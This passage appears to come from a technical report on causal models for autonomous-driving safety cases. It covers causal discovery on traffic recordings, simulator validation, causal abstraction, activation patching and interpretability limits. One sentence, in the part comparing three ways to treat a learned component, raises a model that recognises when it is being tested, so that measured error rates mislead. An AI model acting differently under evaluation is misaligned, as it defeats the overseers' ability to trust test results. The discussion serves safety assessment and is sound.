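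Many methods also assume that the logs include every confounder. But an unrecorded crowd in the street may give the processor more objects to track, which both heats it and causes a backlog. In that case too, the fan would not help. The Fast Causal Inference algorithm allows for hidden common causes and can mark them with two-headed arrows, but it leaves more of the graph undecided. For the three variables in our example, it could not determine the direction of any arrow.

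### Causal discovery on recorded traffic

In a doctoral thesis at Oxford, Howard tested ten causal discovery methods on driving scenes where the causal links were known. In each scene, two cars drive close together in one lane, so the follower has to react to the leader, and at least one other car drives independently of them. A method should find a link between the first two cars and no other links. Some of the methods use Granger causality. They check whether the leader's past speed, added to the follower's own past, improves a prediction of the follower's speed.

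The scenes came from drone recordings of German motorways (the highD data set), from recordings by automated cars in Palo Alto (Woven) and from a simple simulation. Howard scored each method with F1, which is 1 if it finds every true link and reports no false ones:

F1 = 2 × true links found / (2 × true links found + false links + missed links)

| Data | Scenes | Best average F1 | F1 of random guessing |
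|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Woven | 50 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| highD | 115 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

(These figures are from Howard's results table. The accompanying text puts the best result on real data at about 0.565.)

The best method on the motorway data found 80 per cent of the true links, but on average only 12 per cent of the links it reported in a scene were true. Howard did not score the direction of links on this data set, so a reversed arrow counted as correct. Each method's scores come from the best of several settings, chosen with the true links known, so a manufacturer who did not know them would probably do worse.

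Howard gives two main reasons for the gap between simulated and real traffic. The simulated follower always reacted after half a second, whereas real drivers' delays vary, and a real follower sometimes influences the leader by driving up close behind. Interactions are also rare in real traffic. A scene of 30 seconds or less contains a few at most, but each simulated scene contained twelve. Howard picked the Woven scenes by hand for their noticeable reactions, which may explain why the methods did better on them than on the motorway scenes.

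The correct answers are themselves expert judgements. Howard assumed that cars in other lanes were independent, so some of the "false" links may have been real. He avoided rows of three cars because it is unclear whether the first influences the third directly or only through the second.

Howard's program, which uses knowledge about driving, outperforms the ten methods. It divides each drive into actions, such as slowing to a lower speed, and simulates what would have happened without them. If the lead driver's braking changes how good an outcome the following driver can expect from braking, this is evidence of a causal link. However, the program depends on a model of how cars move and what drivers want.

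These results suggest that success on simulated data is poor evidence of success on the road. They do not show that causal discovery would fail on weather and missed pedestrians, where a manufacturer may have 100,000 comparable encounters instead of one short scene.

### Experiments on roads and test tracks

The engineer with the fan can settle her question by experiment. She fits it to half the fleet, chosen at random, and counts backlogs, which are much more common than missed pedestrians. If heat causes backlogs, she should find about 50 per 1,000 encounters in vehicles with the fan and 100 per 1,000 in those without it. If backlogs cause the heat, she should find about 100 per 1,000 in both groups.

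This trial is easy to justify because a fan is unlikely to hurt anyone. Koopmann and colleagues argue that an experiment in real traffic is ethical only if researchers can be reasonably certain that it won't make the traffic more dangerous. They also consider it almost impossible to get informed consent from everyone on the road. An engineer may therefore add lamps to a random half of the cars, but not dim the headlights of the other half to find out how dangerous darkness is.

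Each further cause and each proposed safety measure also needs its own randomised trial, as Koopmann and colleagues point out. The fan trial would provide evidence for the arrow from heat to backlog, but it would not show why heat has this effect or what rain does. With a correct graph, engineers can calculate the effects of many interventions from a single suitable set of observational data. A sensible manufacturer would therefore reserve experiments for arrows that the experts dispute and that would change a decision.

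### When a simulator can replace the road

According to Koopmann and colleagues, simulator results carry over to real traffic only if the causal models of the two are at least interventionally equivalent, meaning that both respond in the same way when someone sets a variable from outside. In a simulator, an engineer can do this as often as she likes, for example by dimming the lights or icing the road. Observational equivalence is not enough, because it only requires the same statistics when nobody intervenes.

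For example, suppose a programmer mistakenly believes that backlogs heat the processor and builds that belief into the simulator. The simulator could still reproduce every figure in the fleet's logs, including the 68 missed pedestrians in 10,000, so comparing its output with the logs would not expose the mistake. It could then wrongly predict that a fan would be useless.

Engineers could look for such mistakes by making the same interventions on a test track and in the simulator, such as switching on the fan or a sprinkler, and comparing the resulting changes. Agreement would support the simulator for those variables and the range of values tested. It would be weaker evidence about black ice if the track had only been wet. A test track also lacks much of what happens in a town. Koopmann and colleagues suggest combining a real prototype with simulated parts. The tyres and brakes could then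 be real while the pedestrians are simulated.

They regard validating simulators as an open problem, with no widely applicable measure of validity and no agreed threshold. They would therefore build and check the causal graph with real data first, and use a simulator to test safety measures only once it validly represents that graph. If engineers took the arrows from the simulator instead, they would only recover what its programmers had put in. For example, a graph based on the CARLA simulations in which heavy rain was harmless would wrongly omit the danger of rain.

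Some simulators are themselves learned components, called "world models", trained on recordings to predict how a scene will continue, sometimes after a chosen action. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, notes that a predictive model may learn that poor visibility goes with a higher risk of collision. However, a safety argument often depends on how safety changes when visibility itself deteriorates.

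Ma and colleagues make a similar point about actions. Recordings contain only the outcomes of actions that drivers chose, so a model can predict what follows an action without identifying what the action would cause. Suppose drivers turn left in front of a pedestrian only after making eye contact with her. The recordings show that pedestrians wait when a car turns, so the world model predicts that they will wait for a driverless car too. The unrecorded eye contact is a hidden common cause of the driver's decision to turn and the pedestrian's decision to wait. Ma and colleagues therefore ask for explicit causal assumptions, supported where possible by controlled or natural experiments and interactive simulation.

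### Checking an expert's graph against data

Koopmann and colleagues propose three measures of how well a graph explains where a dangerous condition comes from. They try the measures on two constructed models of heavy rain, one representing reality and the other an expert's attempt to describe it. Heavy rain has different causes in the two models, whose variables include the season, the climate region and the car's speed. A value of zero means no measured difference.

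| Measure | What it compares | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ρ₁ | How often heavy rain occurs | 0 |
| ρ₂ | Statistical dependencies among the variables | 0.0141 |
| ρ₃ | Strength of the variables' causal influence | 0.0181 |

The first measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), where P and Q are the probabilities of heavy rain in the model and in reality. It is zero here, so it does not reveal the expert's mistake. The second measure detects that the dependencies differ, but Koopmann and colleagues acknowledge that it can establish only observational equivalence.

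For the third, they calculate how strongly each variable influences others along its outgoing arrows, once from real data and once from the model's data. If dₙ is the difference for variable n, then

ρ₃ = √(Σ dₙ²)

The sum leaves out the dangerous condition. This measure uses causal influence, but by definition it applies the same graph to both data sets. If the real data are purely observational, a wrong graph from the right equivalence class can still get a perfect score. An expert who drew T ← B → M and filled in the probabilities from the fleet's logs would score zero on all three measures and could still be wrong about the fan.

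Koopmann and colleagues also outline a statistical test, which starts from the hypothesis that the graph does not explain the data well enough. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on the graph. The experts accept the graph only if the data reject the hypothesis, or if they judge the data sets that do not reject it to be insignificant. Those data sets may be the ones that point to a missing arrow, so a safety case should list each one that the experts set aside and explain why. Koopmann and colleagues have not yet worked out the details of the test, and they offer the three measures as guidance for experts, not as rules for accepting a graph.

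### Structural Causal World Models

*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes a formal description of the conditions under which a system can operate safely. The description covers the environment, the context and the system's internal state, and combines causal dependencies with probabilities and symbolic constraints, which are rules that a computer can check.

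We can see how these parts might fit together by taking a car in fog, again with invented figures. Fog influences the distance at which the detector finds pedestrians, and speed influences the distance the car needs to stop. The constraint is that the car must be able to stop within the detection distance. Suppose that in fog of a given density, the detector finds 99.9 per cent of pedestrians at 18 metres or more. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², the stopping distance is

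s = 0.5v + v² / 14

where v is the speed in metres per second. At 50 km/h the car needs about 21 metres, which breaks the constraint, and at 45 km/h it needs about 17. The engineers can therefore require a limit of 45 km/h in such fog, or a detector that reaches 21 metres. A run-time monitor could measure the fog and slow the car when necessary. If the road is also wet, the car brakes less hard, and the engineers can follow the arrow from rain to stopping distance to see which requirement has to change.

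Zou and colleagues illustrate their method with examples from automated driving, concentrating on hazard analysis and the derivation of safety requirements. They say the model also provides a basis for run-time monitoring and for verifying probabilistic guarantees. Such examples can show that engineers can express a driving problem in this form, but someone would have to compare the resulting requirements with those from another method to find out whether they are better. A computer can check whether a speed limit satisfies the model's constraints, but not whether the model is missing an arrow.

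Gansch and colleagues already calculate interventions in their causal Bayesian network and show how the results differ from the correlations, so the later models did not add interventions to a primarily correlational approach. The phrase "data-driven" in their title may be misleading, because people can choose a network's arrows and use data to fill in its probability tables. The clearer difference is that Zou and colleagues combine the causal model with symbolic constraints, from which engineers can derive requirements.

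A monitor can estimate how likely the detector is to fail in the present fog without a causal model, using how often the detector failed in similar fog, if conditions are otherwise comparable. It needs a causal model to choose a response such as slowing down, because a low miss rate at low speed in the logs may be due to empty streets rather than the speed.

### Graphs too large to check

Experts can check a causal graph by going through the pairs of variables and asking whether either influences the other directly. Ten variables make 45 pairs and thirty make 435, so the work is tedious but feasible, despite the common objection that any realistic graph will be too large for anyone to check. Experts don't have to compare whole graphs, of which there are 25 with three variables and about 4 × 10¹⁸ with ten.

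Koopmann and colleagues keep their graphs small by restricting the context, for example by excluding roadworks from the graph of the slippery road. Every excluded situation then needs its own graph, and the manufacturer has to show that the graphs together cover the conditions in which the car will drive.

Estimating the probabilities is a bigger problem than choosing the arrows. To estimate the effect of low friction, engineers have to adjust for nine variables. With only three levels each, these variables have 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations, many of which would be rare or absent in the logs. Physical equations can reduce the data needed, because an engineer who knows how stopping distance depends on speed does not have to measure it separately at every speed.

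More detail can also make discovery harder. In preliminary experiments, Howard gave the methods several variables for each car, and if anything they did worse. He thinks the strong links within each car, such as the one between acceleration and speed, probably made the weaker links between cars harder to detect.

### Calibrated probabilities and missing variables

A model's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 1 per cent probability happen about 1 per cent of the time. Ma and colleagues argue that calibration cannot resolve uncertainty about missing variables or a wrong structure. The fan example supports their point about structure, because each combination of events has the same probability in all three graphs, so the graphs are equally well calibrated.

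Suppose a model has no variable for the road surface and predicts that the camera misses 1 per cent of pedestrians in good light. The camera actually misses 5.5 per cent on the 10 per cent of streets with new, very dark asphalt, and 0.5 per cent on all other streets. The average is 1 per cent, so the model is calibrated despite the missing variable. But in a town that has just resurfaced all its streets with this asphalt, the camera will miss more than five times as many pedestrians as predicted.

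The objection is weaker if engineers check calibration in smaller groups. In 10,000 encounters the camera misses about 100 pedestrians, about 55 of them on the tenth of streets with dark asphalt. An engineer who marks the misses on a map will see the cluster even if nobody recorded the road surface, and can then inspect those streets. She needs a record related to the missing variable, such as location, and enough misses to form a pattern.

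Searching for clusters cannot reveal a danger that has not yet occurred. Ma and colleagues therefore want a system to expose the limits of its model and to check during operation whether the model's critical assumptions still hold. Engineers who know they tested the camera only on pale road surfaces can record this as an assumption and have the car slow down on dark asphalt. But they can do this only if someone has realised that the road surface might matter.

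## Whether causal structure can be found inside a learned model

Engineers who draw a causal graph of a road know what its variables mean but can rarely intervene on them, since nobody may put ice on a public road. In a neural network, by contrast, an engineer can read every activation (a number the network computes between receiving a picture and giving an answer), set any of them to a chosen value and run the rest of the network as usual. The stored weights also give the exact equations relating the activations. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that in this sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about such a model. But no activation is labelled "crouching pedestrian", so an engineer who wants to extend the car's causal graph into the detector first has to find variables that mean something. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability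 try to do this, mostly with language models.

### Swapping activations in a small network

A causal abstraction is a mapping under which interventions on a detailed system have effects that match those of interventions on a simpler causal model of it. In the version by Geiger and colleagues, the analyst sorts a neural network's activations into groups, one for each variable of the simple model and one for everything the simple model ignores. A rule then translates the activations in each variable's group into a value of that variable. The simple model is an abstraction of the network if setting some activations, running the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the setting first and then running the simple model.

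One of their examples is a network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers. Let the numbers x₁ and x₂ be the braking, in m/s², that two programs in a car demand. The network has three hidden units:

- y₁ ← x₁ − x₂, or 0 if that is negative
- y₂ ← x₂ − x₁, or 0 if that is negative
- y₃ ← x₁ + x₂
- Output: z ← (y₁ + y₂ + y₃) / 2

Two simple models give the right output for every input. "Select" checks which demand is larger and passes that one on. "Combine" adds the difference between the demands to their sum and halves the result. In both models, the first step would have to take place in y₁ and y₂.

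We can tell them apart with an interchange intervention. We run the network on one input, the source, and copy some of the resulting activations into a run on another input, the base.

| | Base | Source | Base with y₁ and y₂ from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 7 and 4 | 2 and 8 | 7 and 4 |
| y₁ and y₂ | 3 and 0 | 0 and 6 | 0 and 6 |
| y₃ | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| Network's output | 7 | 8 | 8.5 |
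| Prediction of "Select" | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Prediction of "Combine" | 7 | 8 | 8.5 |

In the source, the second demand is larger. If y₁ and y₂ determined which demand the network selects, the swap would make it output the base's second demand, 4. It outputs 8.5 instead, as "Combine" predicts. Geiger and colleagues derive a rule like "Select" from this network and present it as an abstraction, but the result of the swap contradicts that rule.

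The difference matters to a safety engineer because the two models predict different failures. Suppose a hardware fault holds y₁ at 0 while the programs demand 7 and 4. The network then outputs 5.5. An engineer who relied on the "Select" model would expect the car to brake at either 7 or 4 and might never test for values in between.

In larger networks, researchers test a sample of swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps for which the network's output matches the simple model's prediction.

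### What a successful patch shows

Activation patching is the same operation done without a complete simple model. The researcher copies activations from one run into another and checks whether the answer changes. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asks small language models who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The correct answer is Scar. When Yavuz copies in the activations of 12 selected neurons from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is, the model outputs "Simba".

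Across three models, patching the selected neurons made the answer begin with the intermediate step in 26 of 32 usable question chains. Patching 12 random neurons never changed an answer. Part of the effect was disruption, however, because patching the selected neurons from an unrelated question also reduced the models' preference for the correct answer, by a median of 85 to 92 per cent. These results therefore do not establish that the selected neurons carry the identity of the main character.

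Another of Yavuz's experiments shows more clearly why a drop in performance after disabling neurons does not prove that they encode the answer. In a model answering questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same for every question.

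A successful patch therefore establishes that the group of neurons can affect the answer, but not what the group represents or that the model needs all of it. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 and found that four to eight neurons were enough to reverse the preference in the *Lion King* question, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 chains where the full group reversed the preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it. These are pilot results from models with at most 1.7 billion parameters.

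### Explanations that pass the same tests

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One was trained on exclusive or (XOR), which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. A car could use this function to raise an alarm when only one of its two sensors, a camera and a radar, reports a pedestrian. A network might compute it as "at least one sensor, but not both", or as "camera only, or radar only".

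The trained network had two hidden layers of three units each. The researchers first removed parts of it in every possible way and found 85 smaller networks, called circuits, that still performed the task perfectly. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. In a second search, they took two candidate algorithms and looked for where each might be running in the network. They found 159 mappings from an algorithm to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

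The number of explanations increased with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping.

Some variety in explanations is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that interpretations depend on the chosen level of abstraction, and that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. We can describe a brake by its hydraulic pressure or by its molecules. But Méloux and colleagues kept the level and purpose of the explanation fixed and still found conflicting explanations. An engineer listing the sensor alarm's failure modes would consider a broken "both" gate under one explanation and a broken "radar only" gate under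 the other.

Networks trained on several functions at once had fewer explanations, so larger models that have to use their units more efficiently may also have fewer. The decline levelled off after four functions, however, and a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that two largely different sets of connections in GPT-2, an older language model, can perform the same task. The model reads a sentence in which one of two people gives something away, and has to name the recipient. The researchers searched for a small set of connections that could do this with all others switched off, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections out of roughly 32,500. Both scored 100 per cent,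 and they shared only 96 connections.

When the researchers removed either set of connections and kept all the others, accuracy dropped to about 46 per cent, no better than guessing between the two names. The remaining set did not take over, although it could do the task on its own, so a safety engineer should not treat the two sets as redundant channels. The search also chose the connections for their success at the task, so a set that works in isolation may not be what the full model normally uses. Chen and colleagues now regard each set as one of many valid mechanisms for the task, rather than the only one.

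### Mappings that supply the algorithm

A network may spread one variable over many activations. Researchers therefore often apply a reversible transformation, called an alignment map, to the activations before a swap and undo it afterwards. Distributed alignment search adjusts the map so that as many swaps as possible have the predicted effect. If the map is too flexible, it can produce that effect whatever the network does.

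Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task fits any network, on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as digital pictures are.
2. Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
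5. The network performs the task correctly.

The result depends mainly on assumptions 2 and 3. Because the activations still contain the whole input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover it, compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and set the activations so that the network gives this answer. The network need not implement the algorithm, because the map already does.

The experiments suggest that this is a practical problem too. Flexible maps reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy on the task of naming the recipient in untrained language models with random weights. This agreement disappeared when the swaps used names that were not in the data used to fit the map. Testing a map on new material is therefore a useful safeguard, although the theorem does not establish how new the material has to be.

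Researchers can also restrict the map, for example to rotations. Sutter and colleagues found that accuracy with such maps rose roughly in line with the model's own ability, but they could not formally justify preferring these maps. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) later showed that even linear maps, including rotations, can join unrelated parts of a network.

Suppose a driving network has a unit w that is 2 on wet roads and −2 on dry ones, but nothing else in the network uses w. Another unit, s, slows the car whenever it is positive. In the test scenes s is always −1, so the car never slows down. An engineer tests whether the sum w + s represents "wet road, so slow down" by swapping its value between wet and dry scenes. The sum is −3 in a dry scene and 1 in a wet one. To give the dry scene the wet value, the swap raises the sum by 4, adding 2 to each unit. This raises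 s to 1, so the car slows down. The opposite swap lowers s to −3, and the car keeps its speed. Every swap between a wet and a dry scene has the predicted effect, although the network never uses the wetness of the road.

An ordinary run on a wet road would expose this mistake. If the car did slow down in rain, but for another reason such as poor contrast, the mistake would be harder to notice because ordinary runs would also fit the wrong explanation. Sutter and colleagues found such false features in trained language models, on tasks involving grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

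### Parts that take over

An intervention can also make an important part look unimportant. When researchers switched off the components that GPT-2 normally uses to name the recipient, backup components that had been mostly inactive took over. Other researchers found similar compensation between layers and named it the hydra effect.

Switching off a component can understate its contribution if a backup takes over. Accident investigators have the same difficulty with pre-emption, where a second cause would have produced the harm anyway. Suppose a main component adds 4 to the score for "pedestrian", and a backup adds 3, but only when the main component is silent. Switching off the main component lowers the score from 4 to 3, so it appears to contribute only 1. One remedy, based on the Halpern–Pearl definition of actual causation, is to hold the backup at zero, its original value, while switching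 off the main component. The score then drops from 4 to 0. To do this in a real network, an engineer has to know where the backup is.

Compensation also limits repairs. If developers disable a mechanism behind a dangerous behaviour, another part of the network may produce the same behaviour. So they need to test the whole repaired network, just as the manufacturer had to test the whole car after adding a jet to wash the camera lens.

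### Stricter tests

Several papers from 2026 try to make such tests harder to pass by accident, or to define more precisely what a pass means. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, separate the inputs for which an explanation predicts the effects of swaps well from those for which it does not. Suppose an explanation of a pedestrian detector is 90 per cent accurate overall, but 99 per cent accurate in good light, which makes up 80 per cent of the test, and 54 per cent accurate in low light. An engineer could use the explanation for daytime driving but should not rely on it at night.

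Besides the usual comparison with random neurons, Yavuz recommends patching in activations from other, comparable inputs, reporting how many neurons it takes to produce the effect, and stating how strongly the model preferred its original answer. The last figure matters because a weak preference is easy to reverse.

Other research looks for conditions under which the data determine the abstraction. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that they do in systems with a low-rank structure, where many small parts carry out similar functions and a few underlying factors can summarise them. The researchers checked the theory on simulated systems whose abstraction they knew, but they could judge the result only qualitatively for a network that does arithmetic. To apply the proof to a detector, a manufacturer would first have to show that the detector has a low-rank structure.

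According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), even perfect agreement under interventions does not show where in the network each variable of the simple model is represented. Anyone who wants to monitor a variable during driving, or repair it, needs to know its location, though a developer who only wants to predict the detector's behaviour may not.

### Shortcuts in the training data

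A correct explanation of a network may reveal that the network has learned the wrong thing. In shortcut learning, a network relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in its training data but not everywhere else. For example, an analyst could correctly describe how a pedestrian detector uses the stripes of a zebra crossing, and the detector would still miss people who cross elsewhere.

A test set in which most people are on crossings would hide a pedestrian detector's reliance on the stripes. An engineer can check for this shortcut without examining the network's internals, by editing the stripes out of pictures and leaving the pedestrians unchanged. The edit is an intervention on the input. A large drop in detections would reveal the shortcut, provided that artefacts of the editing did not cause the drop. The test also depends on someone suspecting the stripes in the first place.

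### Learning the variables from raw data

Causal representation learning aims to find the variables behind raw data and the causal graph that connects them. If the data are the pixels of a picture, the variables might include the light and a pedestrian's distance. Researchers call the variables identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine them, apart from harmless differences such as the unit of measurement.

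Ordinary observations are often not enough to identify the causal factors behind the data. Suppose the pixels in a picture depend on two independent factors, a and b, which have the same normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero. The mixtures (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent and have that same distribution. A program given only pictures therefore cannot determine whether the underlying factors are a and b or these two mixtures.

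Now an engineer changes the lamps, which affects only the variable a. This changes one variable in the correct description but both variables in the other. Assuming that each intervention affects a single variable, the program can reject the mixtures. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that identifying both the variables and their causal structure typically requires observations under several interventions.

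A team on a test track can change the lamps, the distance and the sprinklers one at a time, but would find it much harder to change a pedestrian's posture without also changing her outline, her shadow and the part of her coat that faces the camera. Méloux and colleagues suggest that looking for mechanistic explanations is a form of causal representation learning, and that the constraints needed for a unique explanation may be unrealistic.

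### What robust decisions imply

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data. The result holds for any architecture and training method, whatever the agent's activations look like.

A small example shows how decisions can reveal such a model. An agent chooses whether to slow down, which costs 1, or to keep its speed, which costs 20 if there is ice. It should slow down when the probability of ice is above 5 per cent. We tell the agent that we will ice the road ourselves with probability q and otherwise leave it alone, so that

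P(ice) = q + (1 − q)p

where p is the probability of ice without our help. If the agent starts to slow down at q = 2 per cent, it behaves as if p were about 3.1 per cent.

We then impose frost. The agent slows down at once, so we tell it that we will clear any ice with probability q, and it stops slowing down when q passes 83 per cent. It therefore treats the probability of ice under imposed frost as about 30 per cent. The agent's decisions reflect an arrow from frost to ice, and we found this out without looking inside it.

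The theorem depends on strong assumptions:

- The changes include separate interventions on the relevant variables and random mixtures of such interventions.
- The agent receives information about which change has taken place.
- No single decision is best under every change.
- The agent's decision does not alter the variables that determine how good the decision is.

The last assumption fits a car in traffic poorly, because the car's braking affects what pedestrians and other drivers do. The theorem also excludes tasks in which the probabilities and losses cancel out exactly. If the agent's decisions are only nearly optimal, we can recover its causal model only approximately.

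For a safety case, the theorem's premise, that the system makes good decisions under every relevant change, is harder to establish than its conclusion, that the system has learned a causal model. A manufacturer that could show the premise would already have most of the evidence it needed, and a manufacturer cannot apply the theorem if it has tested only ordinary conditions. The theorem also does not establish where the causal model is in the network or whether anyone could read it.

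It may not apply to simple components either. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a related result for agents that pursue goals over several steps. But it also proves that an optimal "myopic" agent, which considers only the next step, does not have to learn how likely its actions are to lead to each new state. A detector that processes one image at a time has even less need to learn what braking does.

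### Three ways to treat the component

Engineers could draw three different conclusions about a learned component in a safety case.

The most ambitious view is that a learned model's internal structure can directly support a safety claim. Testers cannot wait for every rare condition to occur on the road, but they can run millions of interventions on a network overnight. Geiger and colleagues are optimistic because researchers can measure and manipulate a network's parts with a precision that nobody has for weather or an economy. Someone who knew a pedestrian detector's mechanism could in principle predict how it would treat a pedestrian it had never encountered.

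Safety claims usually depend on arrows being absent from the causal graph. Knowing that the detector uses the pedestrian's outline is of limited use unless the engineer can add that it doesn't also depend on the stripes. A successful patch can support the first claim, but supporting the second requires showing that no other path exists. The results on multiple circuits and backups mainly show that such paths can be overlooked.

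On a more modest view, internal analysis can guide tests and find faults, but only the tests count as evidence for the claim. Suppose 1 pedestrian in 10,000 carries a large umbrella, and the detector misses a tenth of these people. Ordinary testing over 30,000 encounters would probably reveal none of these misses. If an analyst notices that umbrellas suppress the activations associated with people, testers can stage a hundred encounters with large umbrellas and should see about ten misses. If the explanation is wrong, they lose only an afternoon of testing. It therefore matters little whether the explanation is unique, as long as it leads to tests that find faults. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar pragmatic stance, in which an explanation only has to help people predict or control a model.

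The third approach treats the whole component as a single node in the causal graph. Engineers measure its error rate in each relevant condition and surround it with safeguards, such as an independent radar or a speed limit in fog. They do not need to know how the detector works, and they can calculate the car's risk with the methods used for ordinary sensors. But they need to know which conditions matter and have enough data in each. The approach is weakest for a model that may recognise when it is being tested, because the measured error rate is then weak evidence of how the model performs in real use. A reliable view of the model's internals would be most valuable in this case.

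For a pedestrian detector, the third approach currently provides the best basis for a number in a safety case. Internal analysis is most useful for deciding where to measure, since a mechanism an analyst discovers can become a new condition in the table of error rates. None of the experiments above comes close to supporting a claim such as "at most 15 missed pedestrians in 10,000" from internal structure alone. But most of them concern toy networks and short language tasks, so they don't rule out better methods that could support narrower claims.

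### Evidence that could carry a claim

If a manufacturer wanted to rely on internal structure, an assessor would need to know how much of the component's behaviour the explanation covers. A single average is not enough, for the reason Li and colleagues give. The manufacturer should report the explanation's accuracy separately for rain, darkness, unusual postures and the other conditions in the operational design domain, and treat the network as unexplained where that accuracy is low. The manufacturer would still need failure rates for the unexplained part, and these are among the properties of a trained network that Burton already counts as evidence.

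The explanation should also correctly predict the effects of interventions that were not used to construct it. If it does so for all 300 of 300 new interventions, an assessor can be 95 per cent confident that it is wrong about at most 1 per cent of interventions of that kind. This limit may not hold for other kinds of intervention, just as the maps failed on unfamiliar names. The engineers should therefore test the explanation on new pedestrians and new places, and on changes to parts of the network that it treats as irrelevant.

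The rate at which the analysis misses mechanisms is the hardest figure to obtain. One way to estimate it is to plant mechanisms deliberately. Suppose a separate team trains 50 detectors to rely on a shortcut, and the analysts, who don't know what to look for, find it in 45. Their miss rate is then about 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3 to 22 per cent. If a new detector had a 20 per cent chance of containing a dangerous shortcut before the analysis, and the analysts find nothing, the chance falls to about 2.4 per cent, or 5.2 per cent at the upper end of the interval. This is useful evidence, but it assumes that natural shortcuts are no harder to find than planted ones, which may be wrong.

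Finally, the evidence has to remain valid after retraining, which may move a mechanism to other units or replace it. Engineers can apply the old mapping to the new network and repeat the swaps. If the predictions fail, they have to start the analysis again. If the predictions succeed, the old mechanism is probably still there, but the network may have acquired a second one that the old mapping does not cover. The manufacturer would therefore have to check the known mechanisms and search for unknown ones after every update.
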